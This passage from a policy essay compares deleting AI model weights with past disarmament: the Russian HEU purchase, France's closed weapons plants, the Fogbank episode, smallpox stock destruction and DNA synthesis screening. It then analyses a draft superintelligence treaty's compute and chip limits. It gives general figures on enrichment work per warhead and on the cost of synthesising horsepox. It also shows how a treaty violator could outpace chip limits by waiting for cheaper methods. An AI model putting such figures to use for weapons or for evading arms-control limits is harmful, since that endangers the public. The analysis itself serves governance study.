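Current prices might seem to contradict this. Natural uranium had risen to $90.25 a pound by November 2026, according to Lenta.ru's *Цены на важнейший для ядерной энергетики металл выросли* (2026). At that price, the 218 kilograms needed for 1 kilogram of weapons uranium cost about $51,000, more than twice the $21,000 for enrichment. The natural uranium for all 500 tonnes would cost over $25 billion.

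Even at a high price, uranium isn't scarce for a government that wants weapons. The natural uranium for one 25-kilogram warhead would cost about $1.3 million, which is very little compared with the rest of a weapons programme. Several countries mine large quantities, and Canada, Kazakhstan and Australia were the largest suppliers to American reactors in 2025. American companies alone held uranium stocks equivalent to 170 million pounds at the end of that year, enough for about 300 tonnes of HEU. A state can also save uranium by doing more enrichment. A plant that leaves only 0.1 percent U-235 in its tails needs a third less natural uranium but about 50 percent more enrichment work.

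Destroying enriched uranium mainly limits those who can't enrich more themselves. A terrorist group or a state without an enrichment plant could do a great deal with 25 stolen kilograms of HEU and almost nothing with five tonnes of natural uranium. Russia could enrich more uranium at any time and had 700 tonnes of HEU in reserve. Destroying the 500 tonnes made theft less likely, which was the main American motive, but barely limited what Russia could do.

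Weights resemble enriched uranium in these ways. Their raw material is text and other data, much of it freely available, and their value comes from the large amount of computation a developer uses to train them. Thieves who could never afford a training run can use stolen weights, whereas a developer that deletes its own copy can train again. Deletion therefore protects better against theft than against the developer's own government. Even that protection weakens as training gets cheaper, because more groups can afford to train a model of the same ability.

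Destroying part of a stock of HEU does some good, because each kilogram can go into only one weapon. AI models differ in this respect, since destroying nine of a model's ten copies does no good if the remaining one can be duplicated.

### When enrichment got cheaper

Enrichment technology has also improved greatly. The United States enriched most of its Cold War uranium by gaseous diffusion. A diffusion plant pumps uranium gas through porous barriers, and the slightly lighter molecules containing U-235 pass through a little more often. Each barrier separates the isotopes so weakly that the plant needs more than a thousand stages, with compressors to drive the gas through them. A centrifuge plant instead spins the gas at very high speed, so the heavier molecules gather near the wall.

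Diffusion took about 2,400 kilowatt-hours of electricity per SWU, and modern centrifuges take about 50. The energy to make 1 kilogram of weapons uranium therefore fell from around 460,000 kilowatt-hours to less than 10,000. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for diffusion would cost $120 per SWU, more than the full price of a SWU today.

This 48-fold improvement came slowly. The first American diffusion plant began operating in 1945, and the last stopped enriching uranium in 2013. Spread over those 68 years, the improvement averages about 6 percent a year, although the Soviet Union replaced diffusion decades earlier. The compute needed to match an AI model would fall 48-fold in about twenty months if it fell tenfold a year, or in about three and a half years if it fell threefold a year.

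The price of enrichment also no longer reflects the energy it takes, because a centrifuge plant spends most of its money on machines. The $108.70 that American operators paid in 2025 was 11 percent more than a year earlier. It was also above the average of roughly $87 that Russia received under the purchase, but modestly below it after inflation. A state that burned its HEU in 2005 would therefore pay about the same to replace it today as it would have then. Laser enrichment, which several companies are trying to develop, might lower the cost again.

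### A fixed amount of material

Three numbers determine the cost of replacing the material for a weapon: the kilograms needed, the separative work per kilogram, and the price of a unit of work. Centrifuges lowered only the price. Once a state has chosen how much U-235 to leave in the tails, the formula above sets the minimum work for any technology, here 193 SWU per kilogram. Real plants need slightly more.

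Physics also limits how little material a bomb can use. A chain reaction continues only if enough neutrons from each split atom hit another atom before they escape through the surface. A small lump has too much surface for its volume, so it loses too many neutrons. Designers can surround the core with material that reflects neutrons, or compress it with explosives to bring the atoms closer together, and they have become better at both. The Hiroshima bomb used about 64 kilograms of HEU, compared with the 25 used in the calculation for the Russian purchase. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kilograms of plutonium, compared with 4 in the disposition agreement. So eighty years of weapons design have reduced the material needed by a factor of perhaps 1.5 to 2.5, and most of that reduction came early.

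Training a model has only two such numbers, the operations needed and the price of each, and both fell steeply for GPT-2. Enrichment has no counterpart to the fall in operations, which would be physicists repeatedly finding ways to build the same bomb from a third of the uranium they needed the year before.

Suppose that in 2026 a state destroys 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and a model that took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, then decides five years later to replace both. Replacing the uranium still takes about 4,800 separative work units (SWU). If the compute needed to match the model falls threefold a year, near the bottom of the published estimates, replacing the model takes about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP. The 10,000 chips that trained the original in seventeen days could train the replacement in under two hours.

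Models may also have a minimum amount of computation below which no method can produce a given ability. Nobody knows what that minimum is, and nothing so far suggests that anyone is close to it. This makes it much harder to write a lasting limit into a treaty. For decades the IAEA has treated 25 kilograms of U-235 in HEU as roughly the amount needed to make a bomb, and inspectors can still use that figure. A limit on training compute that matched a dangerous ability in 2026 would be too high a year later.

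## Closed nuclear plants and lost skills: when rebuilding gets harder with time

In 1996 France closed the plants that had produced its weapons material, but kept its warheads and its stock of that material. Russia, by contrast, sold its weapons uranium but kept the plants that could enrich more. Uranium burned as fuel costs about as much to replace after ten years as after one, but a closed plant may get harder to replace as its equipment is scrapped and its staff retire. If skill in training AI models faded in the same way, this would offset part of the fall in retraining cost.

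### Marcoule and Pierrelatte

France made its weapons plutonium in reactors at Marcoule, where a chemical plant called UP1 extracted it from the used fuel. A gaseous diffusion plant at Pierrelatte began producing highly enriched uranium in 1967. According to the French atomic energy commission (CEA 2026), France stopped producing plutonium for weapons in 1992. In January 1996, President Chirac announced that France would permanently close all its plants for making weapons material.

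Dismantling began at Pierrelatte straight away. Workers started with the enrichment equipment, because that was the part another bomb programme could have used, and finished dismantling it in 2010. They took apart and shredded 4,000 diffusers, 1,300 tonnes of porous barriers and 1,200 kilometres of piping, and sent 20,000 tonnes of waste to permanent disposal sites. At Marcoule, work on UP1 began in 1997. CEA says the dismantling of G2, a reactor there with 1,200 tonnes of graphite inside three metres of concrete, has reached an "irreversible" stage. This is true only in the narrow sense that nobody can restart G2, since France could build another reactor.

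The cost is known only for the whole programme, which covers more than Marcoule and Pierrelatte. In May 2014, the government replied to *Question écrite n° 44213*, from a member of parliament named Chanteguet, that it had set aside about €6 billion to dismantle CEA's military nuclear sites and had already paid for €2.4 billion of work. Much of the money presumably goes on handling radioactive waste, which France would have had to do eventually whether or not it wanted to make rearmament harder. The energy companies EDF and Areva paid a share at the start because they had a stake in some of the plants, which shows how closely the military and civil industries were connected.

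France kept its civil nuclear fuel industry. At a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, members described how Orano, a company almost 90 percent owned by the French state, still enriches uranium and treats spent fuel. Orano's current enrichment plant stands beside the old military one and can do about 7.5 million separative work units (SWU) a year. At 4,800 SWU per warhead, it could enrich enough uranium for about 1,500 warheads a year. To use the plant this way, France would have to reconfigure centrifuges that now produce reactor fuel and break the promise of peaceful use it made to obtain them.

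France has probably lost the skill of making diffusion barriers for enriching uranium, but it would not need that skill again, because centrifuges do the same job with about a fiftieth of the electricity. Losing a skill makes a step harder to reverse only if nobody has found a better way to do the work in the meantime.

*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* argues that a state with civil nuclear power or submarine reactors can rearm more easily than one without. France has both. In *Toward Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (2024), Joseph Pilat of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory considers what it would take to remove most of this ability to rearm. States might have to give up nuclear power, or at least stop producing weapon-usable material for any purpose, and try to monitor everyone who knows how to make weapons. Pilat expects such monitoring to fail and doubts that governments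 would give up their civil plants.

Still, having the expertise does not make a new plant quick to build. The United States never stopped maintaining nuclear weapons, yet its new uranium facility at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, is six years late. According to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026), an existing building there must keep running until 2035 because of the delay. France's dismantling therefore caused some years of delay, even though it left the industry intact.

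### Tacit knowledge

A disarmed state might have to replace skills as well as plants and materials. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could in a sense be uninvented, because designing them depends on skills that no document contains. Their article, later a chapter of MacKenzie's book *Knowing Machines*, distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which they pass on by working together. For example, most people can ride a bicycle but could not explain how, and children learn by trying.

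Knowledge that has been written down and widely copied is almost impossible to lose, but a tacit skill disappears if the last people who have it retire without training anyone. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that this could happen to nuclear weapons design if the work stopped for perhaps two generations. A state could still build a bomb after that, but the old drawings would not be enough, and learning the skill again might take as long as it did the first time.

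MacKenzie and Spinardi draw part of their evidence from the wartime Manhattan Project, whose physicists thought making the nuclear material would be the hard part. In a summary for The Independent, they write that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

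MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer models only approximate reality, and that they relied on judgement developed over years of nuclear tests and work with experienced colleagues. The designers had a motive to stress judgement, since a test ban was under discussion and many of them opposed it. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement mattered, and neither did the laboratories' computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their models.

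The history of other countries' programmes is harder to interpret. The Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy an American design and had to solve many of the problems again. Every later programme seems to have taken longer than the Manhattan Project, but nearly all of them also had to produce their own uranium or plutonium, usually with less money and urgency, so their length is weak evidence of how hard the design work was. Iraq bought equipment and software abroad and collected the published literature, but after some fifteen years it had no weapon. Its main weakness was a shortage of skilled people, though Israel had also bombed its reactor in 1981, which forced it to use a harder method to get the material.

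This evidence supports the claim that documents alone are not enough. We can infer much less from it about how fast the skill fades, because no nuclear power has stopped work for two generations and then started again.

### Fogbank

The United States stopped making one warhead material for about a decade. The material, code-named Fogbank, is classified and is used in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American arsenal, needed a new supply when it began planning to refurbish the W76 in 2000. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, explains why making more was difficult. The government had made Fogbank in the 1980s and kept few records of the process. The plants shut in the 1990s, and all but a small pilot plant had since been dismantled. Almost everyone who knew how to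 make the material had retired or left.

NNSA knew about the problem and allowed two years of trial production to relearn the process in a new plant. The plant opened about a year late, which left only about a year for trials. In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to fix the fault in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

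GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant on standby. That was about 2 percent of what NNSA then expected the whole W76 programme to cost, though the $69 million does not include the cost of the new plant.

People drew opposite lessons from the episode. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the GAO report revealed terrible management but did not show that expertise was lacking. In the Los Angeles Times article *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*, an NNSA spokesman said the agency had not lost its crucial skills, though he called keeping experienced scientists and training new ones "an ongoing concern". GAO does blame management for the delay, and notes that the year lost in opening the plant almost exactly matches the warhead's delay. But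 the agency would not have planned two years of practice if it still knew how to make Fogbank, so the loss of skill had already lengthened the job before poor management delayed it.

### Why a second attempt can be faster

The main reply to MacKenzie and Spinardi is that a state that cannot recover an old skill can sometimes use newer tools to do without it. In 2000, for example, NNSA considered replacing Fogbank with something cheaper and easier to make, but the agency's computer models were not good enough to show that the replacement would work. By 2007 the models had improved, and NNSA expected to certify the substitute within about two years.

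MacKenzie and Spinardi concede the point Ford later made, that knowing a bomb is possible makes building one easier. The Soviet Union had only a modest research effort until 1945, when the American bombs persuaded its leaders to make building their own a top priority. Britain's first test in 1952 encouraged the French, who concluded that a bomb was easier to build than they had thought. Later programmes also knew which approaches had worked and could concentrate on one. Four countries are known to have followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, and three of them did so faster than the Americans had.

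Civil industry also keeps many of the relevant skills in use. Reactor engineers and weapons engineers handle the same metals and study the same nuclear reactions. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite South Africa, where foreign help with nuclear power made engineers more competent even though it did not go directly to the weapons programme.

These advantages limit how hard reversal can become. A state that has lost all its tacit knowledge still starts with more explicit knowledge and better tools than the first programme had, so the design work should rarely take more effort than it did originally. Fading skill can offset some of that advantage, but it cannot make rebuilding harder indefinitely.

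### Whether AI skill would fade

Large training runs also depend on skill that comes from practice. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Engineers on such a run have to find the faulty machine quickly, restart without losing much work, and judge whether a sudden jump in the model's error will correct itself or ruin the run. Few companies have trained on tens of thousands of chips, and only some of their staff have been responsible for keeping a run going. It is hard to learn these skills on small runs.

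Much of what the leading companies keep secret is explicit rather than tacit knowledge. The code, settings and records that remain after a deletion are explicit, so they do not fade during a halt. Training programs record most of this automatically, whereas the makers of Fogbank left few records. Meta even published the logbook its engineers kept while training its OPT-175B model, including their restarts and wrong guesses. Old code needs some upkeep because chips and the software around them change, but adapting a program that once worked is easier than inventing it.

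AI engineers would also be less likely to have retired. Much of the Fogbank team had retired by the time NNSA needed it, but an engineer who is 30 when a treaty takes effect would be only 40 after a ten-year halt. Many would spend those years in related jobs, such as running large clusters for the models that remained legal, much as Orano's staff still enrich uranium.

Practice is also much cheaper in AI than in weapons design. Bomb designers learned from nuclear tests, which are expensive and easy to detect. Someone out of practice at training models can train a small one in minutes and see at once whether it worked, and the complete code for this is public. A team can't learn everything from small runs that it would from large ones, but it could recover most of the routine skills before risking money on a large run.

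MacKenzie and Spinardi's account includes nothing comparable to the AI models themselves. The two define tacit knowledge as something people cannot effectively store or copy by impersonal means. A model that has learned to write and debug training programs stores a skill of this kind in a file, where it isn't lost through retirement or lack of practice. AI agents have already improved the record training runs for small models with little or no human help. A deletion treaty would remove the best of these models, but the weaker ones, and every open-weight model already published, could still help an inexperienced team. They would be least useful for the largest training runs, because the public text they learned from contains little about such runs.

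A state might not need the rarest skill, running the largest clusters, just as the skill behind France's diffusion barriers became unnecessary. If training requirements fell threefold each year for five years, a hundred chips could train the replacement in the earlier example in about a week, and many engineers have worked at that scale.

If an out-of-practice team wastes nine full runs before the tenth succeeds, it uses ten times the compute of a single run. If the compute needed for a run falls tenfold a year, one year of progress offsets this. If it falls threefold a year, that takes about 25 months. So if research continues, lost skill would raise the compute needed for retraining only temporarily.

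However, research might not continue. Deleting a model does not by itself stop developers from practising, because they can still train whatever the treaty allows. For their skills to fade, an agreement would also have to ban large training runs, and perhaps some of the research behind them. That ban would also slow the fall in the compute needed for retraining, so the nine wasted runs would remain a real expense. Retraining could plausibly get harder with time only under such a ban, and even then the effect would be limited, because the state could still consult the old records and staff.

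The time relearning takes might matter more than its cost. A government can buy more chips to shorten a training run, but it cannot shorten every failed attempt that engineers learn from. NNSA planned on two years for one material. For a state that still has working chips, its old code and a capable open-weight model, several months seems a better guess, though no one has tested it. Other states could use those months to respond if they noticed the work had begun.

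## Smallpox virus: destroying stocks that can be synthesised

The smallpox virus resembles an AI model more closely than enriched uranium or a nuclear plant does, because a text file can describe it completely. Two laboratories, one American and one Russian, hold the last known samples, and governments have argued for three decades about when to destroy them. In that time, researchers published the virus's genetic sequence, and companies began selling made-to-order DNA at ever lower prices. Even if the laboratories destroyed their samples, someone else could now make the virus again.

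### Three decades of postponement

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century (Asher 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). A vaccination campaign led by the World Health Organization (WHO) stopped it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and in 1980 the World Health Assembly, WHO's decision-making body, declared the disease eradicated. Laboratories around the world destroyed their samples of variola, the virus that causes smallpox, or gave them to WHO (The Independent 2014). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory in Siberia, now hold the remaining samples.

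WHO's advisers wanted these last stocks destroyed too. In 1996 the Assembly agreed to destroy them in 1999, but it has postponed the destruction ever since. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2003) and *Smallpox eradication* (2019), two reports to its governing bodies, record most of the steps.

| Year | What the Assembly decided |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Destroy the stocks in 1999, if a later Assembly confirms the date |
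| 1999 | Keep them for research until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | Keep them longer, for research with a time limit |
| 2007 | Keep them, and review all the research in 2010 |
| 2011 | Destroy them, but choose the date later |
| 2014 | Find out what synthetic biology means for the decision |
| 2016 | Have WHO's advisers reconsider which research needs live virus |
| 2019 | Consider up to five more years of research |
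| 2024 | Keep them, and review the matter by 2029 |

The Assembly never formally gave up the aim of destroying the stocks. It tied the date to research on tests, vaccines and drugs for a future outbreak, and there was always another product to finish. The research contributed to tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2018. But Asher notes that a review WHO commissioned in 2010 had already concluded that the stocks serve no essential public health purpose. A treaty that let developers keep a dangerous AI model for safety research would probably face the same requests for more time.

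### From a sequence to a virus

DNA synthesis means building DNA from chemicals according to a written sequence, instead of copying it from a living thing. Researchers published the first complete variola genomes in the early 1990s, when nobody could have made a virus from such a sequence. Around 2000, companies charged roughly $10 for each letter of a synthetic gene, and by the late 2010s some charged about 10 cents. The price therefore fell about 1.3-fold a year, or by half about every two and a half years.

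In response to the Assembly's 2014 request, WHO convened a group of scientists in April 2015 and a wider group of advisers that June. WHO's *The Independent Advisory Group on Public Health Implications of Synthetic Biology Technology* (2015) reports both groups' conclusions. The scientists judged that recreating variola would be complex but had become possible, so the risk of smallpox returning could never again fall to zero. The advisers wrote that even if the two laboratories destroyed their stocks, "the act of destruction is not irrevocable". They thought the virus was no more likely to return from nature than in 1980, but that synthesis had added a risk, which they expected to grow as the technology became cheaper and easier to obtain.

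Some of the advisers pointed out that keeping the virus had helped create the problem. Laboratories still had samples after 1980, so researchers could sequence them, and by 2015 they had sequenced more than 45. If every laboratory had destroyed its samples in 1980, there would have been no genome to publish. Similarly, an AI model's stored answers accumulate the longer it runs.

At the June meeting, someone asked whether CDC and VECTOR could recreate their samples after destroying them. Both laboratories answered that WHO's rules prohibited it. They had also not sequenced every sample, so nobody could have recreated some of the strains. In January 2024 WHO's Director-General reported that the committee overseeing variola research wanted the remaining samples sequenced and the results put in public databases, and that both laboratories had agreed. Sequencing a sample makes it less necessary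 for research, but also makes destroying it less final, because the sequence could be used to recreate the strain.

CDC has already destroyed a small stock of smallpox virus whose sequences survive. In 2014, staff at a US government laboratory in Maryland found forgotten vials from the 1950s, six of which contained live variola. CDC sequenced all six, found one previously unknown strain, and destroyed the vials in front of WHO observers. The discovery also showed that, 34 years after eradication, nobody could be sure that the two official collections were the only ones.

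### Horsepox

In 2016 a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta told WHO's advisers that it had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is a relative of variola, the smallpox virus, and scientists thought it was extinct. The work became public in July 2017. It took about six months, and Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus* put the cost at about $100,000 plus labour. Horsepox is no threat to people, but the same approach could in principle produce variola.

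The horsepox virus that Noyce and Evans synthesised was the largest virus anyone had yet assembled. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018), they write that this suggests any virus can be synthesised. Guarding the known samples of a virus is therefore no longer enough to protect the world from it.

Other scientists disagreed about how much the publication had changed. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, argued that it made no major difference to the likelihood of smallpox returning. The virologist Paul Duprex said in CIDRAP's *Canadian group creates poxvirus, prompting dual-use discussion* that the result should surprise nobody. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, a 2018 opinion article, argues instead that the team had removed uncertainties for anyone trying to make smallpox virus and should not have published the full details. It quotes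 Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who advised WHO, as saying that the horsepox paper contained things he would not have known how to do.

Duprex was right that experts had expected the result, which WHO's scientists had predicted in 2015. But the critics were concerned with how hard the next attempt would be, and on that question their case is stronger. After a success is published, the next team knows that the work can be done and can avoid some of the mistakes, much as later weapons programmes could after the first atomic bombs.

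A government could easily spend $100,000 and assign specialists to the work for half a year. The cost will not fall as fast as the price of DNA, because the laboratory work requires skilled labour, which does not get a hundred times cheaper in two decades.

### The case for destruction after synthesis

People who wanted to keep the smallpox stocks used cheap synthesis as an argument more effectively than those who wanted to destroy them. It could also support destruction, since a government that badly needed the virus for research could make it again. Grant reported in The Scientist in 2014 that Inger Damon of CDC and two colleagues argued that because someone could recreate the virus, the world needed more vaccine research and should not destroy the stocks yet. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*, a 2022 review, goes further and calls destruction "pointless" because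 the virus can be synthesised and forgotten or hidden samples may exist.

Destroying the stocks at CDC and VECTOR would still end the risk of an accident or theft there releasing the virus, even if a laboratory elsewhere could synthesise variola. The purchase of Russia's weapons uranium had the same modest benefit. Donald Henderson, who had led the eradication campaign, still wanted the stocks gone in 2014: "Let's destroy the virus and be done with it." The People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, repeats the demand in *Smallpox eradication* and notes that inspectors keep finding things to improve at both laboratories.

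The scientific case for keeping live virus also depends on the purpose. Geoffrey Smith, the virologist who chaired WHO's research committee, told the 2015 meeting that maintaining the ability to respond to an outbreak did not require live variola, because staff could keep up their skills on related viruses. In 2018 most of the committee thought that developing safer vaccines did not require it either, beyond studies already approved. Members were divided about diagnostic tests, but most thought that developing new drugs still required it.

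By October 2023 the committee had concluded that live virus remained essential to the research it recommended. The Director-General's report lists advances in synthetic biology, falling immunity and the worldwide spread of mpox, a related disease, among the changes that influenced the committee. In May 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus and planned another review for 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. In WHO's account of the discussion, member states noted that the research had helped in mpox emergencies and that everyone should have access to its benefits.

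The United States was still a WHO member when the Assembly made that decision, but it completed its withdrawal in January 2026, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). In a letter that March, members of the U.S. Senate warned that the withdrawal put WHO's oversight of the smallpox stocks at risk, among other things. CDC still admitted WHO's inspectors a few weeks later, and WHO (2026) reported no problem that needed immediate correction. Future inspections in Atlanta seem to depend on American goodwill.

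### Controlling the route back

Anyone can download the sequence, but governments can still restrict the materials and services needed to use it. WHO's rules, revised in 2016, forbid anyone to produce live variola from DNA and bar every laboratory except CDC and VECTOR from holding more than 20 percent of the genome. The 20 percent limit covers only physical DNA, because no rule could now take the published sequence out of circulation.

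The rules are recommendations, which member states are supposed to write into their own laws or safety guidelines. In 2015 WHO's advisers thought it unlikely that any state had done so, which meant that breaking the rules carried no effective penalty. The advisers also suspected that many laboratory workers had never heard of the rules. In 2024 the Director-General was still urging states to adopt them.

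Screening by DNA suppliers is more practical, because it reaches people who ignore WHO. A supplier compares each order with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes the move from voluntary screening by companies to government action in the United States, and similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins suggests that American requirements could spread without a treaty, since foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

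The United States took its largest step so far on 5 November 2026. Under a new national policy, researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers that screen. The government will phase this in over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Science. Endy called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said the policy would make misuse harder, but that parts of its wording are vague and it leaves out researchers without federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins added that it applies only in the United States. The agency in charge also may not get enough money to enforce it.

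Congress could extend the duty to everyone else, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that text for such a law already exists. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post from the funder Sentinel Bio, set goals for 2030 that give some idea of how much work remains. They want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

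Even complete screening would mainly stop private buyers. A government with its own synthesis equipment does not have to order from a supplier, and it would itself enforce the rules at home. Screening also has to continue for as long as the sequence is public, whereas destroying the stocks would take a day. In 2015 the advisers therefore gave much of their attention to preparing for an outbreak, through faster diagnosis, vaccines and drugs. WHO estimated in 2019 that the world had stockpiled 600 to 700 million doses of smallpox vaccine.

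### Where the comparison with AI fails

A genome specifies a virus exactly. WHO's advisers noted that if a natural virus and a recreated one had identical genomes, no test could distinguish them. The only comparable description of an AI model is its weights, and retraining produces different weights. If the aim is to get rid of one particular system, deleting its weights is therefore more final than destroying variola would be.

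The opposite is true if the aim is to remove an ability. Someone who wants smallpox has to reproduce one of a small number of known genomes almost letter for letter, but a state that wants to regain a lost AI capability can use whichever workable design and data are cheapest that year. For the virus, as for uranium, the amount of work stays the same and only its price falls. The compute needed for a replacement model has recently been halving at least four times as fast as the price of synthetic DNA did.

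A DNA supplier can recognise part of the variola genome in an order because the sequence is known. A training run meant to replace a deleted model has no comparable identifying feature, since its code and data may be the same as those of a permitted run. An inspector could still measure the size of the run, which is why proposals for controlling the re-creation of deleted models concentrate on limiting chips and research.

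## A draft superintelligence treaty: keeping retraining expensive by limiting chips and research

The most detailed proposal of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It contains fifteen articles with a commentary on each, and defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It calls on states to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. The draft has no deletion clause, but it aims to keep powerful models expensive to train, and a deletion lasts only as long as retraining stays expensive.

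### Limits on training runs and chips

The United States and China would lead the coalition, whose central rule is that no party may allow a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art when the team chose the limit in August 2025. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must show their code and data in advance, get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and use only techniques on an approved list. Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without approval.

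To enforce the cap, the draft requires states, within 120 days, to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a declared facility, or to declare the facility it is already in, so that inspectors can monitor how the owner uses the chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find clusters of 100,000 chips easily and clusters of 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000 and think anything below 100 may be quite difficult. They chose 16 partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce.

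The treaty's limits are unusually strict. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, compares eight proposals, only four of which set a level of compute above which training is illegal. The treaty sets it at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the other three set it at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, developers limited to 10²⁴ FLOP would need to wait about six years to train a model as capable as one they could train now with 10²⁷.

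### Current models stay in use

The draft does not require states to delete any model, however capable. Companies could keep running their existing models in monitored data centres, which Scher and colleagues present as a reason for countries to join. The draft restricts only changes to these models. It counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training and caps each run at 10²³ FLOP. By the team's count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the main cap by mid-2025. Many of these are open-weight, so the team concluded that states could prevent people from heavily modifying them but not from using them.

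Some useful changes need far less compute than the post-training cap allows. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1's answers used about a ten-thousandth of the cap, and the draft treaty would not have required them to report the run.

The draft treaty leaves old models alone because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues saw no clear sign that running existing models could speed the creation of superintelligence. They warn that once a model can do this, a treaty must control its use as well as its training, which would take much more invasive monitoring. Their judgement of existing models is now out of date, since AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic and AI agents have set records for training small models. A treaty that followed the draft today would leave such systems running.

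### Sixteen chips and a falling threshold

Scher and colleagues argue that limiting chips would not be enough, because better methods let the same chips train stronger models. They use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a cluster a third of the size can reach the same ability in the same time a year later, so inspectors who want to keep that ability out of reach must look for clusters two-thirds smaller each year than the year before.

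The largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored shows how quickly this matters. Nvidia rates an H100 at 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the usual 16-bit precision. At 40 percent utilisation, sixteen of them perform

16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵

operations a second. They would need about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too slow to tempt many violators. After two years of threefold progress, a model of the same ability takes a ninth of the compute, or 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and the same chips finish it in about seven months.

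Scher and colleagues start with a run that takes two years instead of five, because they assume 50 percent utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. On their assumptions, two years of progress shortens the run to less than three months.

| Years of progress | Compute for the same ability, falling threefold a year | Time on 16 H100s | H100s that would take five years | Time on 16 H100s if compute falls tenfold a year |
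|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 16 | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months | 5 | 6 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 7 months | 2 | 18 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 10 weeks | less than 1 | 2 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 8 days | less than 0.1 | 26 minutes |

To preserve the original five-year delay, the coalition would have to lower its limit from sixteen chips to two after two years, and after four years to about a fifth of an H100, roughly the power of a high-end gaming graphics card. Scher and colleagues doubt that inspectors could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. For recent models, the compute needed has probably fallen closer to tenfold a year, so the limit would have to fall to that level in about two years.

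A violator can also finish sooner by waiting. Someone who starts the five-year run on the treaty's first day finishes five years later, but someone who waits nineteen months and then uses the best methods available needs only about eleven more months, finishing two and a half years after the treaty began.

Steady progress at least gives some warning. Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden jumps, such as the Transformer. Ho estimates that it cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. Scher and colleagues also consider alternatives to today's deep learning. If one succeeded with far less compute, limits on chips would hardly restrain it.

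### Lowering the limits

The draft lets the coalition lower its limits as methods improve. Its technical body would test models from monitored training runs, partly to learn what a given amount of compute can now produce. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of that body could change a limit immediately. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

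*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text accompanying the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits on training and chips but a different council. The council's fifteen member states could confirm a lower limit by simple majority after a day of seeking consensus. This procedure suits frequent changes better, although the great powers may not accept being outvoted by smaller states.

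At a threefold rate, the council would need to halve every limit about every eight months to keep the same abilities out of reach. Each cut would make some lawful training runs illegal and bring more people's chips under inspection. A government that wanted the limits to loosen could withhold its approval under the two-member council, without having to propose anything.

According to MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier paper on verification, most graphics cards outside data centres are too weak to need monitoring for now, but as algorithms improve, states will also have to revisit which chips count as relevant.

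### Banning research

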